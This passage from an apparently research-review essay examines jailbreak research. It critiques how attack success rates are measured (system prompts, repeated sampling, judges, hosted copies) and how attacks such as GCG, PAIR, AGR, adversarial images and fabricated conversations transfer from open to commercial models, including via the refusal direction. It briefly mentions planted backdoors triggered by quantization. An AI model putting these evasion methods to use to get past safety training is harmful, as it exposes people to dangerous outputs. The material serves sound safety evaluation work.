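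They also did the reverse. The unfiltered model normally took 125 steps to reach 60%, and the filtered one took 150. After they rescaled the unfiltered model, it took 225 steps, so it seemed more resistant than the filtered model although it had lost no knowledge.

This is a good reason not to treat slow retraining as proof that knowledge is missing. Rosati and colleagues go further, calling the reported resistance an artefact of how the weights are scaled, but their data only partly support that claim. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%. With three runs of each, the gap could be due to chance or a real benefit of filtering.

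Until a defence survives independent attacks, a developer deciding whether to publish weights should assume that some users will have the model without its refusals. Good results reported by a defence's own inventors are not enough. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of harmful training, but the best defence tested by outsiders lasted several hundred steps.

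### Are most jailbreak papers worth writing?

Javier Rando, himself a jailbreak researcher, sharply criticizes the field in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025). He compares it to ImageNet, the image-recognition contest in which teams competed for slightly higher scores. The first jailbreak papers showed that refusals break when the input changes, and GCG and the first automated attacks exposed new ways to exploit this. Many later papers take a model already known to be weak and raise the success rate by perhaps 5%, often with another fictional role-play scenario. Rando points out that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG rather than its slightly better successors.

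Rando cites research on buffer overflows, a classic software flaw, as an example of how a field can do better. After the first famous paper on the flaw, the important work found fundamentally different ways to exploit it or built defences against it, and security researchers did not publish hundreds of variations on that paper. By the same standard, a jailbreak paper should break a defence that its makers call robust, reveal a new kind of weakness, or study a new setting such as AI agents.

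Rando also records three replies from colleagues:

- Researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should share the job. Rando agrees, but still thinks that authors should ask themselves the question.
- Incremental papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this, and would still send newcomers to more promising problems where they can.
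- Systems have in fact become harder to jailbreak. Rando accepts this too, but credits mostly the extra components around closed models. People have still broken every system in some way, and as systems become more closed, outsiders find it harder to tell whether the underlying problem is any nearer to a solution.

The second reply is the hardest to assess, because nobody can know which small result will matter later. Still, the three purposes make Rando's objection more precise. Suppose a paper reports a new role-play that works on 90% of requests to Mistral-7B, the model that complied most readily without an attack in Dubey and colleagues' tests. The result doesn't show the worst case, because retraining the model would work at least as well. Nobody would know whether the role-play works on a commercial model without trying it on one. Nor does the result test a defence, since the model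 hardly had any. The same prompt would be worth a paper if it got past a defence that had resisted every earlier prompt.

Researchers can also use old attacks to answer new questions. Che and colleagues used mostly known methods on a model that was already easy to jailbreak, but their results are useful because they compared the attacks with one another. Defences need this kind of study more than attacks do. Xu and colleagues found far fewer studies of defences than of attacks, and less variety among them, partly because an attacker needs to find only one way past the safeguards.

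## How can a jailbreak measurement on a local model mislead?

Without a jailbreak, Mistral-7B complied with 99 of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench in Dubey and colleagues' baseline test, but with none of them in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026). Dubey and colleagues counted the model as complying if any of 20 replies to a request was unsafe, whereas Kapoor and colleagues checked a single reply, generated by always picking the most likely token. A jailbreak score depends on many choices like this one, and all of them can change while the weights stay the same.

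### System prompts and chat templates

A system prompt is text an operator places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction from the weights of six chat models, then measured the attack success rate on 159 HarmBench requests with and without each model's default system prompt.

| Chat model | With default system prompt | Without it |
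|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2 7B looks far more robust than Qwen 7B with the default prompts, but the two are about equally weak without them. Qwen 7B's result changes by only seven requests out of 159, which could be chance. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording alone does not explain the gap.

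The first column estimates what users could get from a hosted model whose system prompt they cannot remove. The second estimates what someone could get after downloading the model and deleting the prompt. This attack edits the weights, so anyone who can use it can also delete the prompt, which makes 79.9% the relevant figure for Llama 2 7B.

Neither column covers a company that builds an application on the model and writes its own system prompt. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary prompts unrelated to safety also change the score. They ran three known attacks on seven open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests. They built each attack prompt against the model in its default state, then sent the same attack prompt under five system prompts that each described a personality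 trait. The software always chose the most likely token, so random sampling did not affect the comparison.

One attack succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama 2 7B in its default state and on 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. Another attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2% when the system prompt described an agreeable person. Without an attack, the models refused every request in every state.

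In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality gave a higher success rate than the default. That count overstates how regular the effect is, because the highest of five scores will often beat a single score by chance, and in nine of the 18 cases the increase was at most two requests out of 50. The jump to 58% also did not recur on two other test sets, where the same attack on Llama 2 7B scored 0% in every state. But the largest changes are too big to be due to chance. Across 15 everyday role prompts shared online, such as "English Tutor" and "Data Analyst", the attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B ranged from 10% to 86%.

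No trait made every model safer or weaker, so researchers cannot correct for the system prompt with a fixed adjustment. They can instead repeat the test under several plausible prompts and report the range of results.

Mistakes in the chat template are easier to overlook. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, cite earlier experiments in which the template materially changed attack success rates. If a script drops a marker or uses another model's format, the model gets input unlike the conversations in its safety training. Some templates also insert a default system prompt when the researcher supplies none, so leaving the prompt out and sending an empty one can give different results. Warning signs include a reply that continues into an invented user turn and a rate of compliance with plain requests that differs sharply from published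 figures. The surest check is to print the exact text the model receives and compare it with the developer's template.

### One reply or many?

Suppose a model complies with a request 2% of the time. The chance that it refuses 20 times in a row is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so the chance of at least one harmful reply is 33%. In general, for a probability *p* and *k* replies:

*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

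Someone who asks once can expect the 2% success rate, while a persistent attacker can expect the 33%. Comparing one kind of figure with the other can mislead. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper that reported 89% for its own method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for GCG, the gradient-based attack. The new method had 392 replies per request, and GCG had one. Even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

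Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature. They got at least one reply judged harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study with about as many tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a paper that allows its attack 50 tries should show that the attack beats 50 tries of the unaltered request.

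Raising the temperature can raise a model's score over many tries without changing its score on one try. Suppose that at a low temperature a model always complies with two requests out of ten and never with the other eight. It scores 20% whether each request gets one try or 49. If at a higher temperature it complies with each request 20% of the time, it still scores 20% on one try but almost 100% on 49. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2.

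Always picking the top token avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how probable the other replies were. To estimate the probability of a harmful reply, Kapoor and colleagues kept at most two of the most probable next tokens at each step and followed every branch for eight tokens, which gives up to 256 openings per request. A judge model labelled the openings, and they added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The table's fourth column applies the formula above to their estimates, as if every request had the same probability of a harmful reply.

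| Chat model | Harmful top-token replies | Estimated probability of harm | Implied rate over 20 replies | Rate over 20 replies in Dubey and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 8% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 | 8% | Not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 | 99% | 99% |

The exact match for Mistral is partly luck, because real requests differ in how often they succeed and the two groups used different judges. But the calculation shows how the same model can score both 0% and 99%.

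To check their estimates, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full replies for each of 540 combinations of request and jailbreak template per model. Prompts with a higher estimated probability of harm tended to produce more harmful replies, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. The absolute values of the estimates are less certain, because eight tokens often give little indication of how a reply will continue, and a different judge could label the openings differently.

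One run may not settle whether a model refuses a prompt, even at temperature 0, where the software should always pick the most likely token. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that results flipped between refusal and compliance at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Classifying prompts by a single reply put 7.6% of them in the wrong category.

The measured success rate also depends on the attack's settings. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the prompt after seeing the target's reply. Maple and colleagues ran it on Mistral-7B with three instruction templates and one to three rounds. The best template succeeded on 24% of requests after one round and 69% after three. The templates worked on somewhat different requests, so at least one of the three succeeded on 88% of requests. The average over all nine settings was 40%. A paper could truthfully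 report any of these four numbers, so Maple and colleagues ask researchers to publish the result for every setting they tried, along with the best, average and combined rates.

### Which requests, and how many?

Suppose an attack succeeds on 8% of 100 requests. The usual 95% margin of error is:

*1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 100) ≈ 0.053*

If 8% of 100 requests succeed, the true rate over all similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 13%. The gap between Llama-3.1-8B (8%) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (13%) in Dubey and colleagues' test could therefore be chance. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many requests. Sampling more replies to the same 100 doesn't help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from which requests are in the set. The margin-of-error formula also fails at 0%, where it gives a margin of zero, even though zero successes in 100 requests is compatible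 with a true rate of up to 3%.

This margin covers only requests of the same kind, and another test set can give a very different score. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran PAIR on Gemma 2 9B with ten queries per request. It succeeded on 42% of 100 AdvBench requests and 72% of 100 MaliciousInstruct requests, according to the same judge.

Some "harmful" requests used to test jailbreaks are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read through a published set of 160 requests that supposedly broke AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They thought that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities, with seven borderline and two clearly allowed. The original study had reported success rates above 80% for that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and interpreted them as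 a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. A high success rate without any attack can be a sign of this problem. Researchers can check for it by reading the requests that succeeded and reporting each category separately.

### Length limits and compressed weights

Researchers usually cap the length of replies to save computing time. Arditi and colleagues stopped at 512 tokens, as HarmBench recommends. A lower cap can cut off a reply after an agreeable opening, before it turns into a refusal or proves useless. It can also cut the reply off before the harmful part. A reasoning model may reach the cap before it finishes reasoning. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the developers of HarmBench found that success rates fell as replies got longer, possibly because the judge's error rate depends on length. To see whether the cap matters, researchers can count the replies that hit it and rerun those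 prompts with a higher cap.

Quantization introduces small rounding errors, but a downloaded quantized copy may also not work at all. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) documents non-functional quantized models in public registries. If a model produces gibberish, a judge that checks for harmful content will rate it perfectly safe, while one that checks only for refusal phrases will rate it fully jailbroken. *Broken on Arrival* also cites research in which quantization triggered malicious behaviour that someone had planted in a model. A few harmless questions with known answers will expose a broken copy. For subtler changes, researchers can quantize the developer's own weights and rerun part of the test at 16 bits.

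### Can the judge be trusted?

The crudest judge is a list of refusal phrases, which counts any reply without "I'm sorry" or a similar phrase as a success. Park and colleagues compared such a list with the majority view of three people on 100 replies. The list matched the majority on only 62% of the replies and wrongly counted 53% of the harmless ones as successes. GPT-4 matched the majority on 92%.

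An automated judge that closely matches human labels on one sample may not do so on other models and attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The replies came from four open models, in response to both plain requests and jailbreaks. People found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its counts give this figure.) Four other judges, tested on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, did only slightly better than guessing on average. The HarmBench classifier, for instance, correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests.

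The title slightly overstates the problem. The labelled replies are only those the first judge flagged as unsafe. They leave out the obvious refusals that judges handle well, so accuracy over all replies would be higher. But an attack success rate counts the flagged replies, and most of these were false alarms.

False alarms add up when an attack makes many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies. Best-of-N, an attack that resends a request with random changes to its characters, tried each request up to 10,000 times in this study. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

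The correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that people confirm as harmful. If a judge flags 60% of replies and people confirm 30% of those, the corrected rate is 18%. The corrected rate leaves out harmful replies that the judge missed. Using a panel of judges does not solve the problem, because the judges in the study were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

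A judge can also make two equally safe models look different. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it flags, then on average:

*measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)*

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is right 80% of the time on each of two models, both with a true success rate of 50%. The measured success rates are 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because the judge's true positive rate *t* and false positive rate *f* are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough, and people need to label a random sample of replies for each model and attack, including replies the judge did not flag.

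### Is a hosted copy the same model?

Large open models are expensive to run, as *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes, so many people use them through a company that hosts them. The company may compress the weights, use a different template or add a filter without telling its users.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 copies of four Llama models hosted by nine companies in the summer of 2024. The outputs of 11 copies differed from those of Meta's published weights. Outputs from Perplexity's copy of Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

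Their test needs only text. For each of 20 to 25 prompts, they collected an average of ten replies each from the hosted copy and from Meta's weights. They counted the positions at which pairs of replies had the same character. If replies from the same source match each other more than they match replies from the other source, the two sources probably differ. They repeated the comparison with both sets of replies drawn from Meta's weights to find out how large a difference chance alone could produce. Each check cost less than a dollar.

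A failed test does not identify the cause, and a pass is only weak evidence that the model is unchanged because the test can miss small changes. In simulations with altered models, an easier version of the test that compared tokens instead of characters had a median detection rate of 77%. Gao and colleagues used encyclopedia passages, coding problems and ordinary instructions, so their results do not show how much refusals had changed.

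Later audits suggest that the problem has persisted. *DiFR* (2025) found large differences among companies hosting Llama 3.1 8B, and warns that these may come from degraded inference or from "benign" choices such as another chat template, which is not benign for refusal research. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial sellers of access to commercial models, with harmful requests among the prompts. It stresses that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts used. *Broken on Arrival* cites a study that found such checks unreliable when a host quantizes the model or only sometimes substitutes another one.

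API-only models can change without notice too, but researchers can compare a hosted open model with the original. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends collecting repeated samples from each host and from a reference copy, with the same prompts, tokenizer and sampling settings. A jailbreak study can make this comparison with some of its own harmful requests, and repeat it during the experiment in case the service changes.

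### What a paper has to report

A model's name is not enough to identify what the researchers tested. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the repository revision, tokenizer, chat template, weight format and software version among the details that can change a result. For readers to interpret a jailbreak score, a paper should report:

- **The model:** those details, plus the host, the dates and any comparison with the published weights if the researchers did not run the model themselves.
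- **The input:** the full system prompt, or a statement that there was none, and the results under any other system prompts they tried.
- **The replies:** the temperature, the length limit and how many replies reached it.
- **The tries:** how many replies, rounds and attack settings each request got, whether one success was enough, and how the plain request did with the same number of tries.
- **The requests:** which test set they used, how many requests it contained, and the margin of error.
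- **The judge:** its version, its definition of harm, and its error rates against human labels for each model and attack.

Researchers should also record every reply and its label. Chouldechova and colleagues found that without records this detailed, they often cannot correct a misleading comparison afterwards.

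## Do attacks found on open models work on API-only models?

Some do, but success depends heavily on the kind of attack and the target model. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes optimised on open models such as Vicuna also worked on, or "transferred" to, the public versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard and, far less often, Anthropic's Claude. Newer tests have had more mixed results. In one from 2026, gibberish suffixes almost never worked on two commercial models, while some attacks written in ordinary language worked on most requests.

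### Suffixes, readable prompts and images

In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared seven attacks. They developed each one on Qwen3-8B, then sent the prompts that worked to two commercial reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows four of the seven attacks.

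| Attack | Success on Qwen3-8B | Success on o4-mini | Success on Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, which adds a suffix found with gradients | 21.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the prompt | 32.0% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| H-CoT, which inserts fabricated reasoning | 90.7% | 43.3% | 44.7% |
| AGR, the new attack | 96.0% | 64.0% | 71.3% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 150 requests. If that is the size, GCG succeeded on 32 requests to Qwen3-8B, three to o4-mini and four to Gemini. It failed on most requests even on Qwen3-8B, the model it was developed on, and only about a tenth of its successes transferred. Roughly 70% of AGR's successes transferred. For PAIR, the figure was 58% on o4-mini and 85% on Gemini, so its low transfer rates come largely from its low success rate on Qwen3-8B.

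The gap between GCG and AGR probably comes from the text they produce. GCG's suffixes are gibberish fitted to one model, and filters that detect unnatural text catch them more easily. AGR's prompts are fluent, so other models can follow them too. Access to the weights can't explain the gap, because both attacks use Qwen3-8B's internals. AGR trains a small network to choose among 17 ways of rewriting a prompt, and rewards it when Qwen3-8B's attention shifts in a way typical of successful jailbreaks.

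Gradients are more useful for attacks that use images than for those that use text, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount and a token can't. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised a single image to accompany any harmful request, using Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model that accepts images. Such attacks can overfit badly. UMK, an earlier method that combines an image with a suffix, succeeded on 70% of AdvBench requests to Qwen2-VL-7B but averaged 5% on five other open models, about the same as no attack.

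Cui and colleagues reduced the overfitting by randomly shifting, rotating and resizing the image during the search. They also rewarded replies with roughly the right meaning instead of one exact opening. Their image averaged 52% on the same five open models but was much less effective on commercial ones.

| Commercial model | No attack | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 39% |
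| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

GPT-5 complied with a quarter of requests with the image and nearly as many without it, so the last column alone doesn't show the image's effect. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are consistent with a test of 50 requests, in which case GPT-5's increase would be a single request. Claude's lower rate could be due to chance.

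Cui and colleagues attribute the weak results on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the models' size. In tests on the Qwen family, the attack transferred better when the surrogate was larger and worse when the target was larger. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also newer than the other three commercial models, so better safety training could explain the results equally well.

### Which commercial models resisted

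Two other tests from 2026 used text attacks on a wider range of commercial models. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) used fabricated conversations, in which the attacker writes both sides of several earlier turns so that the harmful request looks like the next step in an ongoing discussion. An automated search developed these conversations against OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The researchers then replayed 40 that had received the maximum harm score, unchanged, on the commercial models.

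In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from attack prompts written by a specially trained model. They used gradients on Qwen2.5-14B to improve the prompts, then converted the results back into text.

| Surrogate | Commercial target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o mini | 90.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | 70.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
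| gpt-oss-120b | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed only their best attacks on GPT-5, so the 70% figure is not the chance that an arbitrary harmful request would succeed. The model they had developed the attacks on, gpt-oss-120b, also judged the replies. The fabricated turns may account for only part of the attacks' success. On gpt-oss-120b, the last message of the conversation got a harmful answer for 48% of requests when sent alone, compared with 90% for the whole conversation.

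Wu and colleagues' success rates have a similar problem. Their starting prompts already succeeded on 21% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, and the optimised prompts succeeded on 41%. Some of the 20.8% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore come from the starting prompts rather than from anything learned on Qwen2.5-14B.

Claude models had the lowest attack success rates in both tests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 26 of the 40 conversations outright and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25, while the OpenAI and Google models each refused between zero and four. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues credit Anthropic's safety training. That is plausible, but a provider's filter can also block a reply. Wu and colleagues list filters, model size and safety training as possible reasons for the lower rates on commercial models, and say their experiments can't separate the effects of the three.

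Transfer also depends on the choice of surrogate. Conversations developed on gpt-oss-120b worked 72% of the time on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but those developed on the 20b model worked 24% of the time on the 120b. Conversations developed on Qwen3-8B worked 2% of the time on gpt-oss-120b. An attack may succeed on a surrogate that is easy to jailbreak without overcoming much resistance, so researchers learn little about the target when such an attack fails to transfer.

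Every commercial model in these four tests now has a successor, so the percentages describe older models. The difference between gibberish suffixes and readable prompts is a better guide to current models than any single percentage, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one paper.

### Does a transferable suffix push against the refusal direction?

Zou and colleagues found that a string fitted to one model can also work on another. One explanation starts from the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described.

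In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used GCG to optimise 100 suffixes for each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. They did this on four open models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B), for a total of 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on requests it had not been optimised for, and looked for properties that predicted success.

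Suppose *a* is the model's activation for the plain request, *b* is its activation once the suffix is added, and *r̂* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Three of the properties are then:

- **Starting refusal,** *a · r̂*: how strongly the plain request already points towards refusal.
- **Push,** *a · r̂ − b · r̂*: how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal.
- **Sideways shift:** how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction.

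In a toy model with three numbers per activation, let *r̂* be (1, 0, 0). A request with activation (2.5, 0.8, 1) has a starting refusal of 2.5. If a suffix moves the activation to (0.5, 1.1, 1.4), the push is 2.5 − 0.5, or 2. The other two coordinates change by 0.3 and 0.4, so the sideways shift is √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5.

Requests with a low starting refusal were easier to jailbreak, and suffixes with a strong push transferred more often. The sideways shift mattered less, and its importance varied between models. Ball and colleagues also used these findings to modify existing attacks, which raised the attacks' success rates. That improvement is better evidence than a correlation alone that the push contributes to transfer.

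Ball and colleagues tested 990,000 combinations of suffix and request per model. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in success when a suffix optimised for one was used on the other. Some suffixes even failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others. This fits the idea that a suffix acts on refusal in general rather than on the topic of the request.

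Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on the same model. For transfer between models, Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. The explanation could extend to commercial models if the same suffix also pushes their activations away from refusal.

### Do similar models share jailbreaks?

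A second answer is that two models share jailbreaks when they represent prompts in similar ways. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He tested this on 20 open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten replies from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts.

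To compare two models, they ran both on 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded an activation for each one. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. The similarity score is the overlap between the two models' lists:

*similarity = pairs of neighbours in both models / pairs of neighbours in either model*

If two models shared 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the score would be 50/150, or about 0.33. The score works for models whose activations have different lengths, because it depends only on which prompts are neighbours. Using harmless prompts keeps refusal from affecting the result.

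Angell and colleagues then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They defined strength as the average harmfulness of the first model's ten replies, and counted the jailbreak as successful on the second model if the most harmful of its ten replies passed a threshold. Strength always predicted success well between very similar models. Between dissimilar models, how well it did so varied, and some of these pairs also shared many jailbreaks. Strength predicted success more closely among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

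The study covers 380 pairs, but it counts each pair in both directions and averages the two, leaving 190 separate comparisons. Averaging also hides the asymmetry between easy and hard models that appears in the other studies. The prompts that work best on the surrogate don't always transfer best. Wu and colleagues ran two searches on Qwen2.5-14B, one for the strongest prompts and one for prompts where small changes tend to flip the verdict between safe and unsafe. The second search did worse on Qwen2.5-14B itself but transferred better to every target.

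Similar models often come from the same developer, so shared training data or safety methods could cause both the similarity and the transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar on purpose. In three pairs from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's replies, using only harmless requests. They also mixed in the first model's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. The trained model became more similar to the model it imitated, and jailbreaks developed on it worked better on that model than before.

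This may help explain the 2023 results, because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT conversations and so had learned to imitate one of the chatbots that Zou and colleagues attacked.

The two explanations are compatible. If two models represent prompts similarly, a suffix that pushes one away from refusal may well do the same to the other. No one has tested either explanation directly on a commercial model, because both tests require access to the model's activations.

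### Identically trained models

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (October 2026) found that two models with the same data and the same safety training often don't break on the same jailbreaks.

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models. It includes 25 data recipes (each a choice of text sources, filters and proportions) and three pretraining runs for each recipe. The runs differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 chat models with 1 billion parameters each.

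Every model then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the share of replies that did not refuse and compared these shares between models. They call two models from the same pretraining run "MZ twins", after monozygotic twins.

| Kind of pair | What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
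| MZ twins | Pretraining run, data and safety training | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Same recipe | Data and safety training | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Cross-recipe | Safety training only | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The last column gives the chance that a jailbreak that was reliable on one model was also reliable on the other, where "reliable" means that the model did not refuse in at least 90% of its replies. Even a perfect copy would score below 100%, because a model whose true non-refusal rate on a prompt is exactly 90% will reach at least 18 of 20 replies only about 68% of the time. So the 75% for twins reflects sampling noise as well as real differences.

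Changing only the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, far more than the further drop of 0.032 when the data changed too. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes.

Chang and colleagues also repeated one model's pretraining twice with its original seed, on their own hardware. These copies differed from the original nearly as much as a run with a new seed did. Small differences in GPU arithmetic can evidently grow during training until the finished models fail on different prompts.

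The best attack also varied between models. The researchers compared 91 jailbreak templates and found that the same one was most successful on both models in 67% of twin pairs, but in only 27% of same-recipe pairs. The low figure is partly due to near-ties, since each template had only 5 to 24 prompts. But when one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order still reversed 25% of the time on a second run of the same recipe, compared with 2% on a twin.

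The models were small, and the study counts any reply that isn't a refusal, even if it is harmless. The automated judge also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, but a check against human labels lowered this to 28%. Twins still agreed more than same-recipe pairs when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies by hand. The pattern also held at 150 million and 300 million parameters, and with other safety data on one recipe.

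#### Judging a training method from one model

Suppose a laboratory tests a new way to train refusal on one base model and finds that a well-known jailbreak no longer works. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that the jailbreak might have worked if the base model had come from another training run. A good method can also look bad because the test happened to include prompts that the model from this run was especially vulnerable to.

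Overall success rates are more reliable than rankings of attacks, but one model is still a poor basis for comparison. Chang and colleagues measured how often each model failed to refuse, averaged over all the jailbreaks. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the differences between models, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples for 19%. Comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the opposite order from the six-model averages 23% of the time. A recipe's average, estimated from one model, had a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. With three pretraining runs, the standard error fell to 2.0 points.

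These figures come from comparisons of pretraining data, but the same reasoning applies to safety training. If a laboratory tries two methods on the same base model, the pretraining run can't explain the difference in results. The laboratory still needs to train with the examples in several different orders, and it can't assume that the better method would also do better on another base model. Repeating the comparison on two or three pretraining runs would address this, but the compute required rises quickly. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours. Laboratories can instead test a method first on small models such as DataDecide's, for which several runs already exist.

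The results also suggest that even if a company published all the data and code behind a commercial model, a surrogate built from them might break on somewhat different prompts. But 59% of reliable jailbreaks carried over between models trained on different data, so models with the same safety training share many weaknesses.

Safety training aimed at a particular attack can remove far more. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three open models with a defence that misleads searches for suffixes. Suffixes optimised on the original models had a zero success rate on the fine-tuned versions, not counting any successes that the defence could trace. A provider that trains against suffixes could likewise block attacks like Zou and colleagues', while the model remained vulnerable to other kinds.

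### How to interpret a success or a failure

If a prompt developed on Qwen3-8B gets a harmful answer from o4-mini and the plain request doesn't, that single success shows that an outsider could exploit a weakness in o4-mini on the day of the test. The result applies to the whole service, since the prompt also got past any filters. A success rate, however, means little without the rate for plain requests, as Cui and colleagues' figures for GPT-5 show.

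A successful transfer also suggests the two models share some weakness, but it doesn't show what that weakness is. A suffix might reduce refusal in the open model by lowering activation along its refusal direction, but work on the commercial model for a different reason.

A failed transfer is much weaker evidence. The attack may have been fitted too closely to the surrogate, a filter may have blocked it, or the provider may have trained against that prompt after someone published it. Chang and colleagues found that a prompt can also fail on a second model with exactly the same data and safety training, so its failure on a commercial model doesn't prove that the model was trained better. In tests by Lin and colleagues, GCG had a success rate of only 2% on o4-mini, which would have made the model look very safe if they had tried no other attack, but AGR reached 64%.

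The same caution applies to the low rates for Claude, because Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed conversations that they had developed on another company's model and never adapted to Claude. Their search needs only a model's replies, so a tester with Anthropic's permission could run it directly against Claude. That would measure much better how well Claude resists this kind of attack.

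## Do findings about the internals of open models hold for larger and closed ones?

Anyone can test a prompt developed on Qwen3-8B by pasting it into a commercial chatbot, but outsiders cannot test a refusal direction there because the company keeps the chatbot's activations private. They have to judge whether a finding applies to closed models from how well it holds across open ones, or rely on what companies publish about their own models.

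### A method, a kind of structure or a particular vector

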